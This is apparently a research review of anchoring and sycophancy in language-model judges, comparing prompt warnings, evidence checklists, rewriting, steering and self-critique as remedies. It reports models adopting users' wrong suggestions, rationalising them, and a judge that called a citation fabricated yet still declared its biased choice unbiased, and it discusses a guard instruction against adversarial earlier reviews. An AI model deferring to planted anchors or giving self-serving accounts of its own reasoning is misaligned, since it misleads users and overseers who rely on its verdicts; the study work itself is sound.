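Deferring to the anchor is the clearest example of accidental alignment, because the same behaviour gives a wrong verdict whenever the anchor is wrong. Better investigation is the easiest to defend as an improvement, because anyone can check the new evidence without relying on the anchor.

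Re-weighing is harder to assess, partly because Brown and colleagues classify it differently when it does harm. One agent identified a museum's two-stringed Chinese fiddle as a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, a type of huqin. The clean judge's majority verdict was that this was close enough, but the anchored judge called it a factual error and failed the work. The correct verdict in the answer key was "pass", so Brown and colleagues classed the flip as over-trust. If the correct verdict had been "fail", the same reasoning could have counted as a helpful re-weighing of evidence.

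If we class helpful flips in the same way as harmful ones, deference and re-weighing together account for 67% of them, close to the share of the Claude judges' harmful flips that came from over-trust. Similar behaviour may therefore cause most flips of both kinds, with a flip looking like an improvement when the new verdict matches the answer key.

For the two Claude judges, 30% of helpful flips were due to better investigation. At that rate, about 24 of Sonnet's 81 helpful flips would rest on new evidence, compared with 78 harmful flips. This is a rough estimate because Brown and colleagues classified individual runs from a sample of attempts, including runs that graded other aspects of the work.

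### Four attempted remedies

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet from the anchor. The guard was a one-line instruction that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. The evidence checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. The "learned skill" was a set of judging rules distilled from the judge's past runs. The fourth remedy added a second review, without tools, that overturned any fail verdict that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

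The last column shows estimated accuracy, calculated from the two flip rates with the earlier formula for anchored accuracy. The calculation uses a clean accuracy of 75%, assumed to be the same with or without the remedy.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Estimated accuracy with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Guard | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68% |
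| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| Second review of fails | 16% | 29% | 70% |

The table's rates without a remedy differ from Sonnet's 11% and 33% in the main test, and Brown and colleagues don't explain why. So the table is better for comparing the remedies with each other than with the earlier results.

The guard worked best, removing 72% of the harmful flips and 60% of the helpful ones. Brown and colleagues emphasise that it prevented more helpful flips than harmful ones, which is true in percentage points: the helpful rate fell by 18 and the harmful rate by 13. But Sonnet started with about three correct verdicts for every wrong one that the anchor might fix, so on these figures the guard would recover most of the accuracy lost to the anchor. Some of the lost helpful flips were probably deference, though Brown and colleagues didn't report which kinds the guard removed.

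The evidence checklist did little to prevent harmful flips, perhaps because a judge that relies too heavily on the anchor already has the evidence and can cite it. The second review examined only fail verdicts, so it could not catch bad work that the judge had passed because of an anchor.

Brown and colleagues wrote the guard knowing what kind of anchor it would face. They say the learned skill names no specific anchor, but it includes a warning that a claim of earlier expert review is not evidence, which almost describes the anchor in the test. They accept that both remedies would probably do worse against a suggestion that their author hadn't foreseen. They also tested the remedies only on Sonnet, the judge with the lowest harmful flip rate, so we can't tell from the results how well a guard would protect Opus.

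## How does genuine debiasing differ from a lucky suggestion?

A lucky suggestion and genuine debiasing can produce the same score on a single test, but only debiasing keeps the model's answers the same whichever option the prompt suggests.

### Four conditions for debiasing

A change to a prompt or a model counts as debiasing if it meets four conditions:

- Independence: answers don't depend on the anchor's value or direction.
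- Clean accuracy: the model is at least as accurate as before when there is no anchor.
- Lasting benefit: the improvement remains when the anchor moves to another answer.
- Responsiveness: the model still changes its answer when it receives evidence that bears on the question.

An answer should be independent of an uninformative anchor, because an answer that varies with the anchor is partly a copy of it. Testing for this independence requires anchors that point in opposite directions. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six models the same question with the user's opinion pointing first one way and then the other. They divided how often a model gave a particular answer when nudged towards it by how often it gave that answer when nudged away, then took the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the nudges made no overall difference.

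On disputes from an online forum, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it blamed the writer of the post about 3.3 times as often when the user blamed the writer as when the user defended them. On debate questions where the user sounded certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.35, so its answers shifted away from the user's opinion. That is also a failure of independence, because the opinion still changed the answer.

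Clean accuracy matters because a model can stop depending on an anchor by becoming useless. Bhalla and Gligorić point out that a model that says "yes" to everything would score 0 on this measure of anchor dependence, so they checked that their debiased models still gave both answers. When there is an answer key, a stronger check is to compare accuracy without an anchor before and after the change.

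To count as genuine debiasing, a remedy must still help when the anchor is moved, because it may work in only one direction. For example, the second review that Brown and colleagues tried could overturn a false "fail" but not a false "pass". If a remedy made answers fully independent of the anchor, its benefit would be certain to last, but real remedies usually leave some dependence. Moving the anchor shows whether the improvement came from that dependence.

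Responsiveness matters because a model that ignores everything it reads will resist every misleading suggestion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggestions that contradicted their first answers. Half of the suggestions were right. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When they came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Opus's resistance to users' suggestions may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to change its answers.

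System prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions were correlated at 0.87. Training can have a similar side effect. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, whereas training on a mix of good and bad persuasion improved both abilities.

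Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a measure that covers independence and responsiveness together. The model sees the same high and low numbers twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source. For each source,

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number).

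Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one. Suppose the true value is 2,000 and the two numbers are 3,000 and 1,333. If a model answers 2,100 and 1,900 when the numbers come from the random source, its index is 0.12. If it answers 2,700 and 1,500 when they come from the reliable source, its index is 0.72, and its selectivity is 0.60. Low selectivity isn't always a fault, because both numbers are wrong and a model that knows the true value can reasonably ignore them.

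### The anchor gap

To measure the anchor gap (accuracy with right anchors minus accuracy with wrong ones), researchers need to use the same questions for both, because people tend to suggest right answers to easy questions, on which the model would do better even if it never read the suggestion. With f again as the share of anchors that are right, the earlier formula becomes

anchored accuracy = accuracy when the anchor is wrong + f × anchor gap.

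With a gap of zero, accuracy doesn't depend on how many anchors are right.

In the running four-option example, the model scores 60% without suggestions, 87% with right ones and 32% with wrong ones. Suppose its system prompt contains stale suggestions that are right a quarter of the time, so it scores 46%. Three invented replacements for that system prompt all raise the score to 60%:

- The lucky anchor takes its suggestions from a different old file, which happens to be right on 51% of the test questions.
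- The "ignore all context" prompt keeps the stale suggestions but tells the model to use only the question and its own knowledge.
- The debiasing prompt also keeps them, but tells the model to give no weight to unsupported answers and to use any relevant documents.

Suppose that the model follows the last two prompts perfectly, and that a helpful document would normally raise its accuracy to 90%.

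| Test | Lucky anchor | Ignore all context | Debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independence: accuracy with right and wrong anchors | Fails: 87% and 32% | Passes: 60% and 60% | Passes: 60% and 60% |
| Clean accuracy: no anchor | Passes: 60% | Passes: 60% | Passes: 60% |
| Lasting benefit: every anchor moved to a wrong answer | Fails: 32% | Passes: 60% | Passes: 60% |
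| Responsiveness: helpful document, no anchor | Passes: 90% | Fails: 60% | Passes: 90% |

The anchor gap is 55 points for the lucky anchor and zero for the other two prompts, which can be distinguished only by using the document. A small gap can also be misleading if the questions are too easy for any suggestion to do much damage, or if the model follows suggestions on some questions and moves away from them on others.

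### Gains that are neither anchoring nor debiasing

A prompt can also raise accuracy by getting the model to do the task better, in which case accuracy rises whether the suggestion is right, wrong or absent. In the running example, if a better prompt raised clean accuracy from 60% to 70% and suggestions still added 1.5 to the log-odds, accuracy would rise from 87% to 91% with right suggestions and from 32% to 42% with wrong ones. The gap would shrink only from 55 points to 49, so the model would be more accurate but nearly as easy to sway.

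Asking a model to reconsider its answer can produce a gain of this kind. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could use up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to respond, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. With a limit of 96 tokens, there was no gain. The improvement isn't the result of a lucky anchor, because the challenge proposes no answer for the model to copy. It isn't debiasing either, because the model still gave up right answers without being given a reason.

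### Accuracy gains from unrelated prompts

A system prompt can score well even when it seems unrelated to the task. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for such prompts automatically. One high-scoring prompt told the model it was an archivist who feeds each inquiry into a fire until a single symbol survives.

For each benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidate prompts. A filter rejected any that used words from the subject or from advice on problem-solving, such as "equation" or "proof" for mathematics. The team scored the candidates on training questions, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations, repeating this for three rounds. They chose the winner on separate validation questions and measured its accuracy on a third set, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the reported scores.

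The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and other subjects. The team compared the unrelated prompts with seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that tailors prompts to a benchmark.

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
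| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Only the two larger models scored clearly higher with the unrelated prompts than with the general-purpose ones. The table has no score for a model without any of these prompts, so the gains are relative to other prompts, not to the model's ordinary performance.

Batorski and colleagues tested several explanations for the winning prompts' success. Length wasn't the cause, since PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long on average. Relevance to the task didn't seem to be the cause either, since the winning prompts were about as far in meaning from the task descriptions as random text was, by a numerical measure. The prompts didn't even need to be coherent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with prompts made mostly of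 gibberish, 54.4% with coherent unrelated prompts and 41.1% with the best general-purpose prompt.

The prompts also transferred poorly. OLMo scored 89.7% on school arithmetic problems with prompts found for it on those problems, but only 14.2% with prompts found for it on medical questions. Batorski and colleagues conclude that the prompts work by constraining the form of the reply, in ways that depend on the model and benchmark.

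Much of the gain may come simply from getting the model to answer before it runs out of space. The team limited replies to 256 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it answers. Many of the winning prompts forbid description and demand a single result, and even the gibberish included a few English words asking for a direct answer. When the team searched for one prompt to use on all seven benchmarks, the best one for Qwen3.5-27B told it to leave out explanations. That prompt averaged 73.3%, about the same as the separate prompts for each benchmark. The form of the reply could also explain some of the poor transfer, because a prompt that demands an option letter is useless for arithmetic.

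Some of the prompts were also more related to the task than they looked. One described choosing a beam for a bridge when five of the six on offer were flawed, which is similar to picking the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

The same search could produce prompts that act almost like an anchor. When the team selected prompts that made the model choose option A, Qwen3.5-27B chose it at least 98.9% of the time on three benchmarks. One of these prompts was about the first visible breath in a cave and never told the model to pick the first option. A prompt can therefore favour an option without naming it, and moving the correct answers to other letters would show whether a gain in accuracy depends on that preference.

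### A bias score of zero can hide a loss of judgment

An instruction can remove a bias and still fail the test of responsiveness. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers or call a tie. One answer was plain, and the other displayed source titles, citation markers or similar features. The judges received one of five increasingly strict instructions about how to treat these features.

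In 100 close pairs, both answers were correct and the cited one was slightly less specific. Human annotators mostly rated these pairs as ties. When told simply to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the cited one in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek V4-Flash in 24.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.0%. All four stricter instructions reduced these figures to zero.

In another 100 pairs, the answers differed more in quality. Both final answers were still correct, but the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

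| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation style, length and polish | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then the quality of support | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |

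The collapse in the last row is mostly due to the instruction, which told the judges to disregard differences in support. The row above it is more worrying, because Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons even though the judges could use the quality of support to break a tie. The mildest warning had already eliminated wins for the cited answer in the close pairs, so the stricter wording made judges less discriminating without improving that measure.

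A check for obvious mistakes would have missed the problem, because the judges still chose the correct answer in at least 93% of the reported comparisons where the other answer was plainly wrong.

A two-step method avoided this loss. The judge first rewrote both answers as records of their claims and support, without the citations, and then compared the records. With this method, all three judges chose the better answer in at least 97% of the pairs with a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues caution that the first step records missing support, so part of the judging may already happen in that step.

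### Is it rational to follow a source that is usually right?

An anchor gap is not a fault if the suggestions come from a good source and the size of the model's shift matches the source's reliability. By the Bayesian benchmark described earlier, a shift of 1.5 in log-odds is correct for a source that is right about 60% of the time on four-option questions and whose mistakes are spread evenly, but too large for a source that does no better than chance.

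The four frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a suggestion more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. The user's false claims had a similar effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so the effect wasn't simply sycophancy. But a shift that grows with the source's reliability can still be the wrong size, as it was for the small models that Guo and colleagues tested.

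Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. In their own test, half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. A model that adopted the same share a of each kind would get a/2 + (1 − a)/2 of its answers right. This is one half for any value of a, so we couldn't tell from the model's accuracy how often it had followed the suggestions.

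By this standard, the lucky anchor in the invented example doesn't justify the model's shift, even on questions where the anchor is right. If the old file's suggestions were also right 51% of the time on new questions, well above the 25% expected from chance, the file would be a useful source, and the system prompt should state where the suggestions came from and how reliable they are.

### If accuracy rises, does the reason matter?

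The reason for the gain matters because people measure accuracy on questions whose answers they know and then use the model on others, where the gain may not carry over. If the lucky anchor's suggestions were right on only 25% of new questions, accuracy would fall from 60% to 46%, while the debiased model would stay at 60%.

A gain that doesn't come from an anchor can also depend on the mix of questions. Lee notes that a challenge helps only if accuracy beforehand is below a break-even point of g/(g + h), where g and h are again the helpful and harmful flip rates. OLMo-2-7B started at 59.0% on MMLU and gained 2.2 points. On a set of school science questions, it started at 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points. Both changes could be due to chance.

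The correction and abandonment rates can also change between benchmarks. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% on the science questions. At its MMLU rates, it would have lost 5.6 points there, but it gained 3.9 because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers.

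## Do warnings and debiasing prompts remove the effect of an anchor?

The same warning can protect a model from an anchor on one task and fail to protect it on another. Kapetanovic and colleagues found both outcomes with GPT-4.1 in their study of random prior scores.

### What a random prior score does to a grade

The team gave eight AI judges 20 fixed texts, five each from summarising, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which wasn't one of the judges, wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. The judges graded each text from 0 to 5 in three conditions. In the clean condition, the user message contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a random prior score, always below the acceptance mark of 4.

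Each judge graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls. Of these, 185,271 returned a usable grade. The table compares the third condition with the clean one.

| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in share of texts accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
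| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in grades was statistically clear for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. Even a small drop can matter near the acceptance mark. Gemma's average grade fell by only 0.07, but the share of texts it accepted fell by 5.7 percentage points. The two rises in acceptance could be due to chance.

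These shifts came from the whole block of metadata, not necessarily from the number in it. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade was 5.00 in the clean condition, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an attempt number and a prior score. Raising that prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely changed the probability that the grade began with a 4 rather than a 5.

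### A flat slope can hide an unchanged shift

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 with a single summary. They either instructed the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring or warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. For each version of the prompt, they ran 100 clean calls and 100 calls at each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

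| Added instruction | Clean grade | Grade with metadata | Total shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Without a warning, raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 raised the grade by about 0.77. With the warning, the same increase made almost no difference to the grade. Comparing only high and low prior scores would therefore make the warning look successful.

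The total shift leads to the opposite conclusion, because the metadata still lowered the grade by nearly half a point with the warning in place, whatever the prior score was. A constant shift has a slope of zero, so only a comparison with the clean condition can detect it.

Comparing only the grades given with metadata would also be misleading. The warning raised their average from 3.82 to 4.04, past the acceptance mark, but it raised the clean grade by slightly more. All the prior scores were failing ones, so the test can't show whether the judge reacted to the presence of metadata or to the information that the text had failed before.

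Step-by-step analysis made the judge more sensitive to the anchor by both measures. It also used 17.7% more tokens than the plain prompt, while the warning used 6.2% more.

### The same warning on labelled messages

The warning worked better on data with known answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

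GPT-4.1 then classified all of them, with and without a wrong label in the metadata. For the 222 samples, the wrong label was the one the classifier had mistakenly given. For the 219, the team picked one of the two wrong labels at random. Each cell shows accuracy without the wrong label and then with it, and the last column pools the two groups.

| Added instruction | 219 the classifier got right | 222 the classifier got wrong | All 441 |
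|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% → 68.5% | 21.6% → 11.3% | 48.8% → 39.7% |
| Analyse step by step | 68.0% → 62.6% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 52.4% → 42.4% |
| Disregard the metadata | 74.4% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 22.5% | 51.9% → 48.3% |

On the first group, a wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.76 points without the warning and 0.00 points with it. But the zero is a net change. Seven right answers still switched to the wrong label, so at least seven wrong answers must have become right. Those corrections can't have come from the anchor, because it was always wrong. The zero is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6.

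On the second group, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with the warning in place. These labels were probably more plausible. GPT-4.1 chose the classifier's wrong label for 66% of the samples even without seeing it, compared with 11% for the randomly picked labels in the first group. Raising an option's log-odds has little effect when the model was very unlikely to choose it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label. In real use, the classifier's label would have been right about half the time, as often as GPT-4.1 was by itself. A warning to disregard the label could therefore lead the model to ignore useful evidence.

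### Debiasing instructions can backfire on judgment

Anchoring may be harder to remove with a prompt than some other biases. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for example a reminder to rely only on objective facts. They sorted biases into four families, and the effect of the instructions varied widely between them:

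- Response biases, such as choosing the first option in a survey, improved by 40.5 points on a measure of independence from position.
- Social biases improved by 5.9 points of accuracy.
- Information-processing biases, such as favouring whichever product comes first in a comparison, worsened by about 1 point.
- Judgment biases, which include anchoring, worsened by 4.4 points of accuracy.

For judgment biases, "accuracy" means agreement with the model's answer to the same question without the biasing text, so a model that was wrong both times could still count as accurate. This family of biases also includes sunk costs, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo, so the 4.4 points aren't specific to anchors. The large gain on response biases is also hard to interpret, since a model that answered at random would make choices independent of position.

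The team also looked for traces of these biases inside Llama and Qwen. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell biased prompts from debiased ones. The probe was right more than 99% of the time, but largely because only the debiased prompts contained an extra instruction.

They therefore wrote paired prompts that had the same structure and mentioned the same mental shortcut. For judgment biases, one prompt encouraged the model to treat earlier examples as a guide to future performance, and the other discouraged this. The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy. This rules out the extra instruction as an explanation, but the probes might be detecting the advice about the shortcut rather than the bias itself.

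The next step was to change the internal activity directly, a method known as activation steering. The team averaged the difference in activity between the paired prompts to get a direction v, then subtracted a multiple of it as the model answered:

new activity = old activity − α × v.

A larger α means stronger steering. At the best settings, steering reduced the rate of biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, the settings for judgment biases lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19.0 points and Llama's by less than 1 point.

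Steering in random directions reduced bias nearly as much as steering in the learned directions, which were ahead by only 1.6%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Some may also be due to chance, because the team searched 93 combinations of strength and layer for each model, using 100 samples per family.

### Ignoring a hint or balancing it with another

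Lou and Sun told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore an expert's hint, but the instruction had almost no effect. They tested it on the 12 forecasting questions in their set whose hints came from a named forecaster. On the median question, the gap between GPT-4's answers under the high and low hints was 92% of the gap between the hints themselves without the instruction, and 91% with it. For GPT-4o, it was 95% without the instruction and 97% with it.

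The instruction may have worked poorly because it described the hint as an expert's answer while telling the model to ignore it. But step-by-step reasoning, stating general principles first and reflecting on a draft answer did little better, leaving GPT-4's figure between 88% and 94%. In the SynAnchors test described earlier, telling models to think carefully also failed to reduce anchoring.

Lou and Sun then showed GPT-4 both hints at once, on the theory that people make better judgments when they gather information from several angles. Without a hint, GPT-4 put the temperature in Ottawa at 68°F, halfway between the two hints. With both hints, its answers averaged 68.5°F. The method worked about this well on eight of the 12 questions, where one hint was above the answer GPT-4 gave without a hint and the other was below it.

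On the other four questions, the answers stayed well away from the clean ones. In one case, the clean answer was 234,700 and both hints pushed the estimate up, so GPT-4 averaged about 453,500 when given both. The model was still following the hints, which cancelled out only when they pushed in opposite directions. Choosing a balanced pair requires a rough idea of the clean answer, and anyone who has that could leave both hints out.

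### Letting the model rewrite the prompt

Another approach is to have the model remove the misleading text before it answers. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this "selfhelp" in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models to rewrite a prompt so that it would not bias a reviewer, then used the rewritten prompt instead of the original.

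Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts worked well against framing, where the wording of a question affects the answer. With the original prompts, GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of invented university applicants when asked whether to admit them, but 78.0% when asked whether to reject them. With the rewritten prompts, the rates were 27.0% and 28.0%. A general warning to be mindful of cognitive bias didn't help, leaving the rates at 36.0% and 83.0%.

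Anchoring was harder to deal with in this test because the anchors were the model's own decisions about earlier applicants in the same conversation, so there was no sentence to delete. Echterhoff and colleagues instead showed each model all the applicants and its decisions, and invited it to change any decisions that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of its decisions and GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.2%, while the Llama models changed 40% and 52%. The applicants were invented and had no correct outcome, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

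Showing models examples of biased behaviour sometimes only seemed to reduce bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 65.0% of female applicants and 56.5% of male applicants as good at mathematics, although their records were otherwise identical. After the model saw an example of the correct behaviour, the gap almost vanished, but only because the model now rated fewer than 1% of either group that way.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, turned rewriting into a repeated diagnosis:

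1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and marks any that might cause bias.
2. It identifies the kind of bias in each marked sentence.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove the bias.
4. It repeats these steps until it finds no more bias, then answers.

The test used two-option questions in finance, medicine and law. Some prompts contained one misleading cue, such as a claim that most people chose a particular answer, and others combined three. The table shows GPT-4o's percentage accuracy on 100 questions per cell.

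| Remedy | Finance, crowd cue | Medicine, crowd cue | Law, crowd cue | Finance, three cues | Medicine, three cues | Law, three cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 63 | 85 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Warning about bias | 94 | 90 | 89 | 50 | 0 | 33 |
| One rewrite | 92 | 90 | 93 | 88 | 77 | 85 |
| Repeated diagnosis | 93 | 91 | 95 | 96 | 88 | 94 |

The crowd cue is the closest to a planted answer, and a simple warning worked nearly as well against it as repeated diagnosis. Rewriting had a much larger advantage over a warning when three cues were combined, and with some single cues. One cue threatened GPT-4o with severe punishment for a mistake if it chose one option, but no punishment if it chose the other. The option that carried the threat was the correct one. With a warning, GPT-4o scored 53% in finance, 14% in medicine and 70% in law against this cue, compared with 96%, 90% and 92%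 after one rewrite. Step-by-step reasoning again lowered accuracy, to 83%, 53% and 76% with the crowd cue.

These high scores are hard to interpret. The cues always pointed to the wrong option, so a model could score 100% by doing the opposite of every cue. Lyu and colleagues also didn't report accuracy on the same questions without cues, so we can't tell whether the rewritten prompts restored the model's normal performance.

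A rewrite can also delete useful evidence. One cue was a claim that 70% of the questions in the set had a particular answer. The claim was misleading in this test, but if true, it would be a base rate that a good forecaster should use.

Both methods depend on the model recognising which text is biased. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* that this ability can be superficial for social bias. Llama2-7B-Chat was good at identifying bias in one benchmark but also classified more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. Such a model could remove sound information along with the anchor. Llama 2 is old, however, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about current models. The researchers also found that some benchmarks lead models to give evasive answers, and warned that flawed metrics may explain the apparent success of earlier methods.

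### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

A judge can also look for bias after it has reached a verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on three models. In the first, a warning named the bias before the judge compared two answers. In the second, self-critique, the judge made its choice, examined it for signs of the bias and then decided again. They tested seven biases with 500 samples each, and self-critique improved the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias.

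Two of the seven resemble an anchor. In one, the prompt included a claim about which answer most people preferred. In the other, the wrong answer contained made-up citations and the right one had none. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Majority claim: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Fake citations: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
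| gpt-oss-120b | 88.4 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Self-critique worked slightly better than the warning against the majority claim, but worse against fake citations. Of the 106 citation samples that Opus initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique 28. Opus typically wrote in its critique that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its original choice had been unbiased.

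Self-critique also worked less well when Opus was told to look for "any systematic bias" rather than a specific kind. Its accuracy with fake citations was 80.8%, and with the majority claim it was 95.4%, the same as without a remedy. An operator who doesn't know that a prompt contains an anchor may therefore gain little from self-critique.

In the citation test, a judge could score perfectly by always rejecting the answer with citations. To rule that out, researchers would need samples in which the right answer has the citations. This matters because Zhao and colleagues, as described earlier, found that strict instructions about citations made some judges worse at recognising real differences in quality.

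### When a request to check the reasoning backfires

A misleading prompt often contains both a wrong answer and an argument for it. In *MISP-Bench* (2026), Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee separated the two, using 1,430 medical multiple-choice questions and 294 mathematics problems. According to Yesil Science's summary, they tested ten open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters under 13 versions of the prompt. The misleading suggestions came from the user.

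One version added an instruction to verify the reasoning first. Some models recovered accuracy and others didn't change, but four of the ten did worse. Whether the instruction backfired was related to a model's capacity for reasoning rather than its size. One explanation is that models unable to find the flaw use the extra reasoning to justify the user's mistake. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in medical questions, where reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary prompts but could also lead models to rationalise a user's wrong suggestion.

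In seven of the ten models, a wrong answer and a bad argument together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't justify Yesil Science's inference that a defence needs to neutralise only one of them. Suppose that a wrong answer alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, a bad argument alone by 15 and the two together by 28. Removing the argument would recover only 8 points, because the wrong answer would still lower accuracy by 20.

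Models adopted the wrong answer 78% of the time when it matched a common mistake and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. Avena and colleagues also chose wrong answers that reflect typical errors of human intuition, so their results may overstate the effect of an arbitrary number left in a prompt.

### Which methods count as debiasing?

None of these studies shows that a prompt meets all four conditions for debiasing (independence, clean accuracy, lasting benefit and responsiveness), and most lack the comparisons needed to show this.

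| Study and methods | Measured accuracy without the anchor? | Compared right and wrong anchors? |
|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues: warning, step-by-step analysis | Yes, on the compliance data | No |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues: steering | Yes, on 25 other benchmarks | No |
| Lou and Sun: ignoring the hint, reasoning, both hints | No, only compared with the model's clean answers | No |
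| Echterhoff and colleagues: rewriting, revising decisions | No, the applicants had no correct outcome | No |
| Lyu and colleagues: repeated diagnosis | No | No |
| Yin and colleagues: warning, self-critique | No | Not for fake citations |

Warnings helped most when they named the misleading cue and the question had a definite answer, so they seem most worth trying in those cases. They did little for grades and forecasts, where a model has less to check a number against. Brown and colleagues' guard fits this pattern because it named the kind of anchor and protected pass-or-fail verdicts, but it also prevented many helpful flips. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish the pattern firmly.

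Every method should also be compared with removing the irrelevant text. An answer can't depend on a prior score that the model never sees, and removal needs no extra reasoning. Kapetanovic and colleagues call removal the direct safeguard where the workflow allows it.

The right comparison for a debiasing prompt is the same prompt with the anchor removed, as their compliance data show. With the warning in place, GPT-4.1 classified 48.3% of all the samples correctly when the wrong label was present and 51.9% when it was absent. With neither the warning nor the label, it classified 48.8% correctly. Comparing 48.3% with 48.8% makes the warning look almost as good as removing the label. However, the warning also improved accuracy for some reason unrelated to the label, and that gain hid part of the loss the label was still causing.

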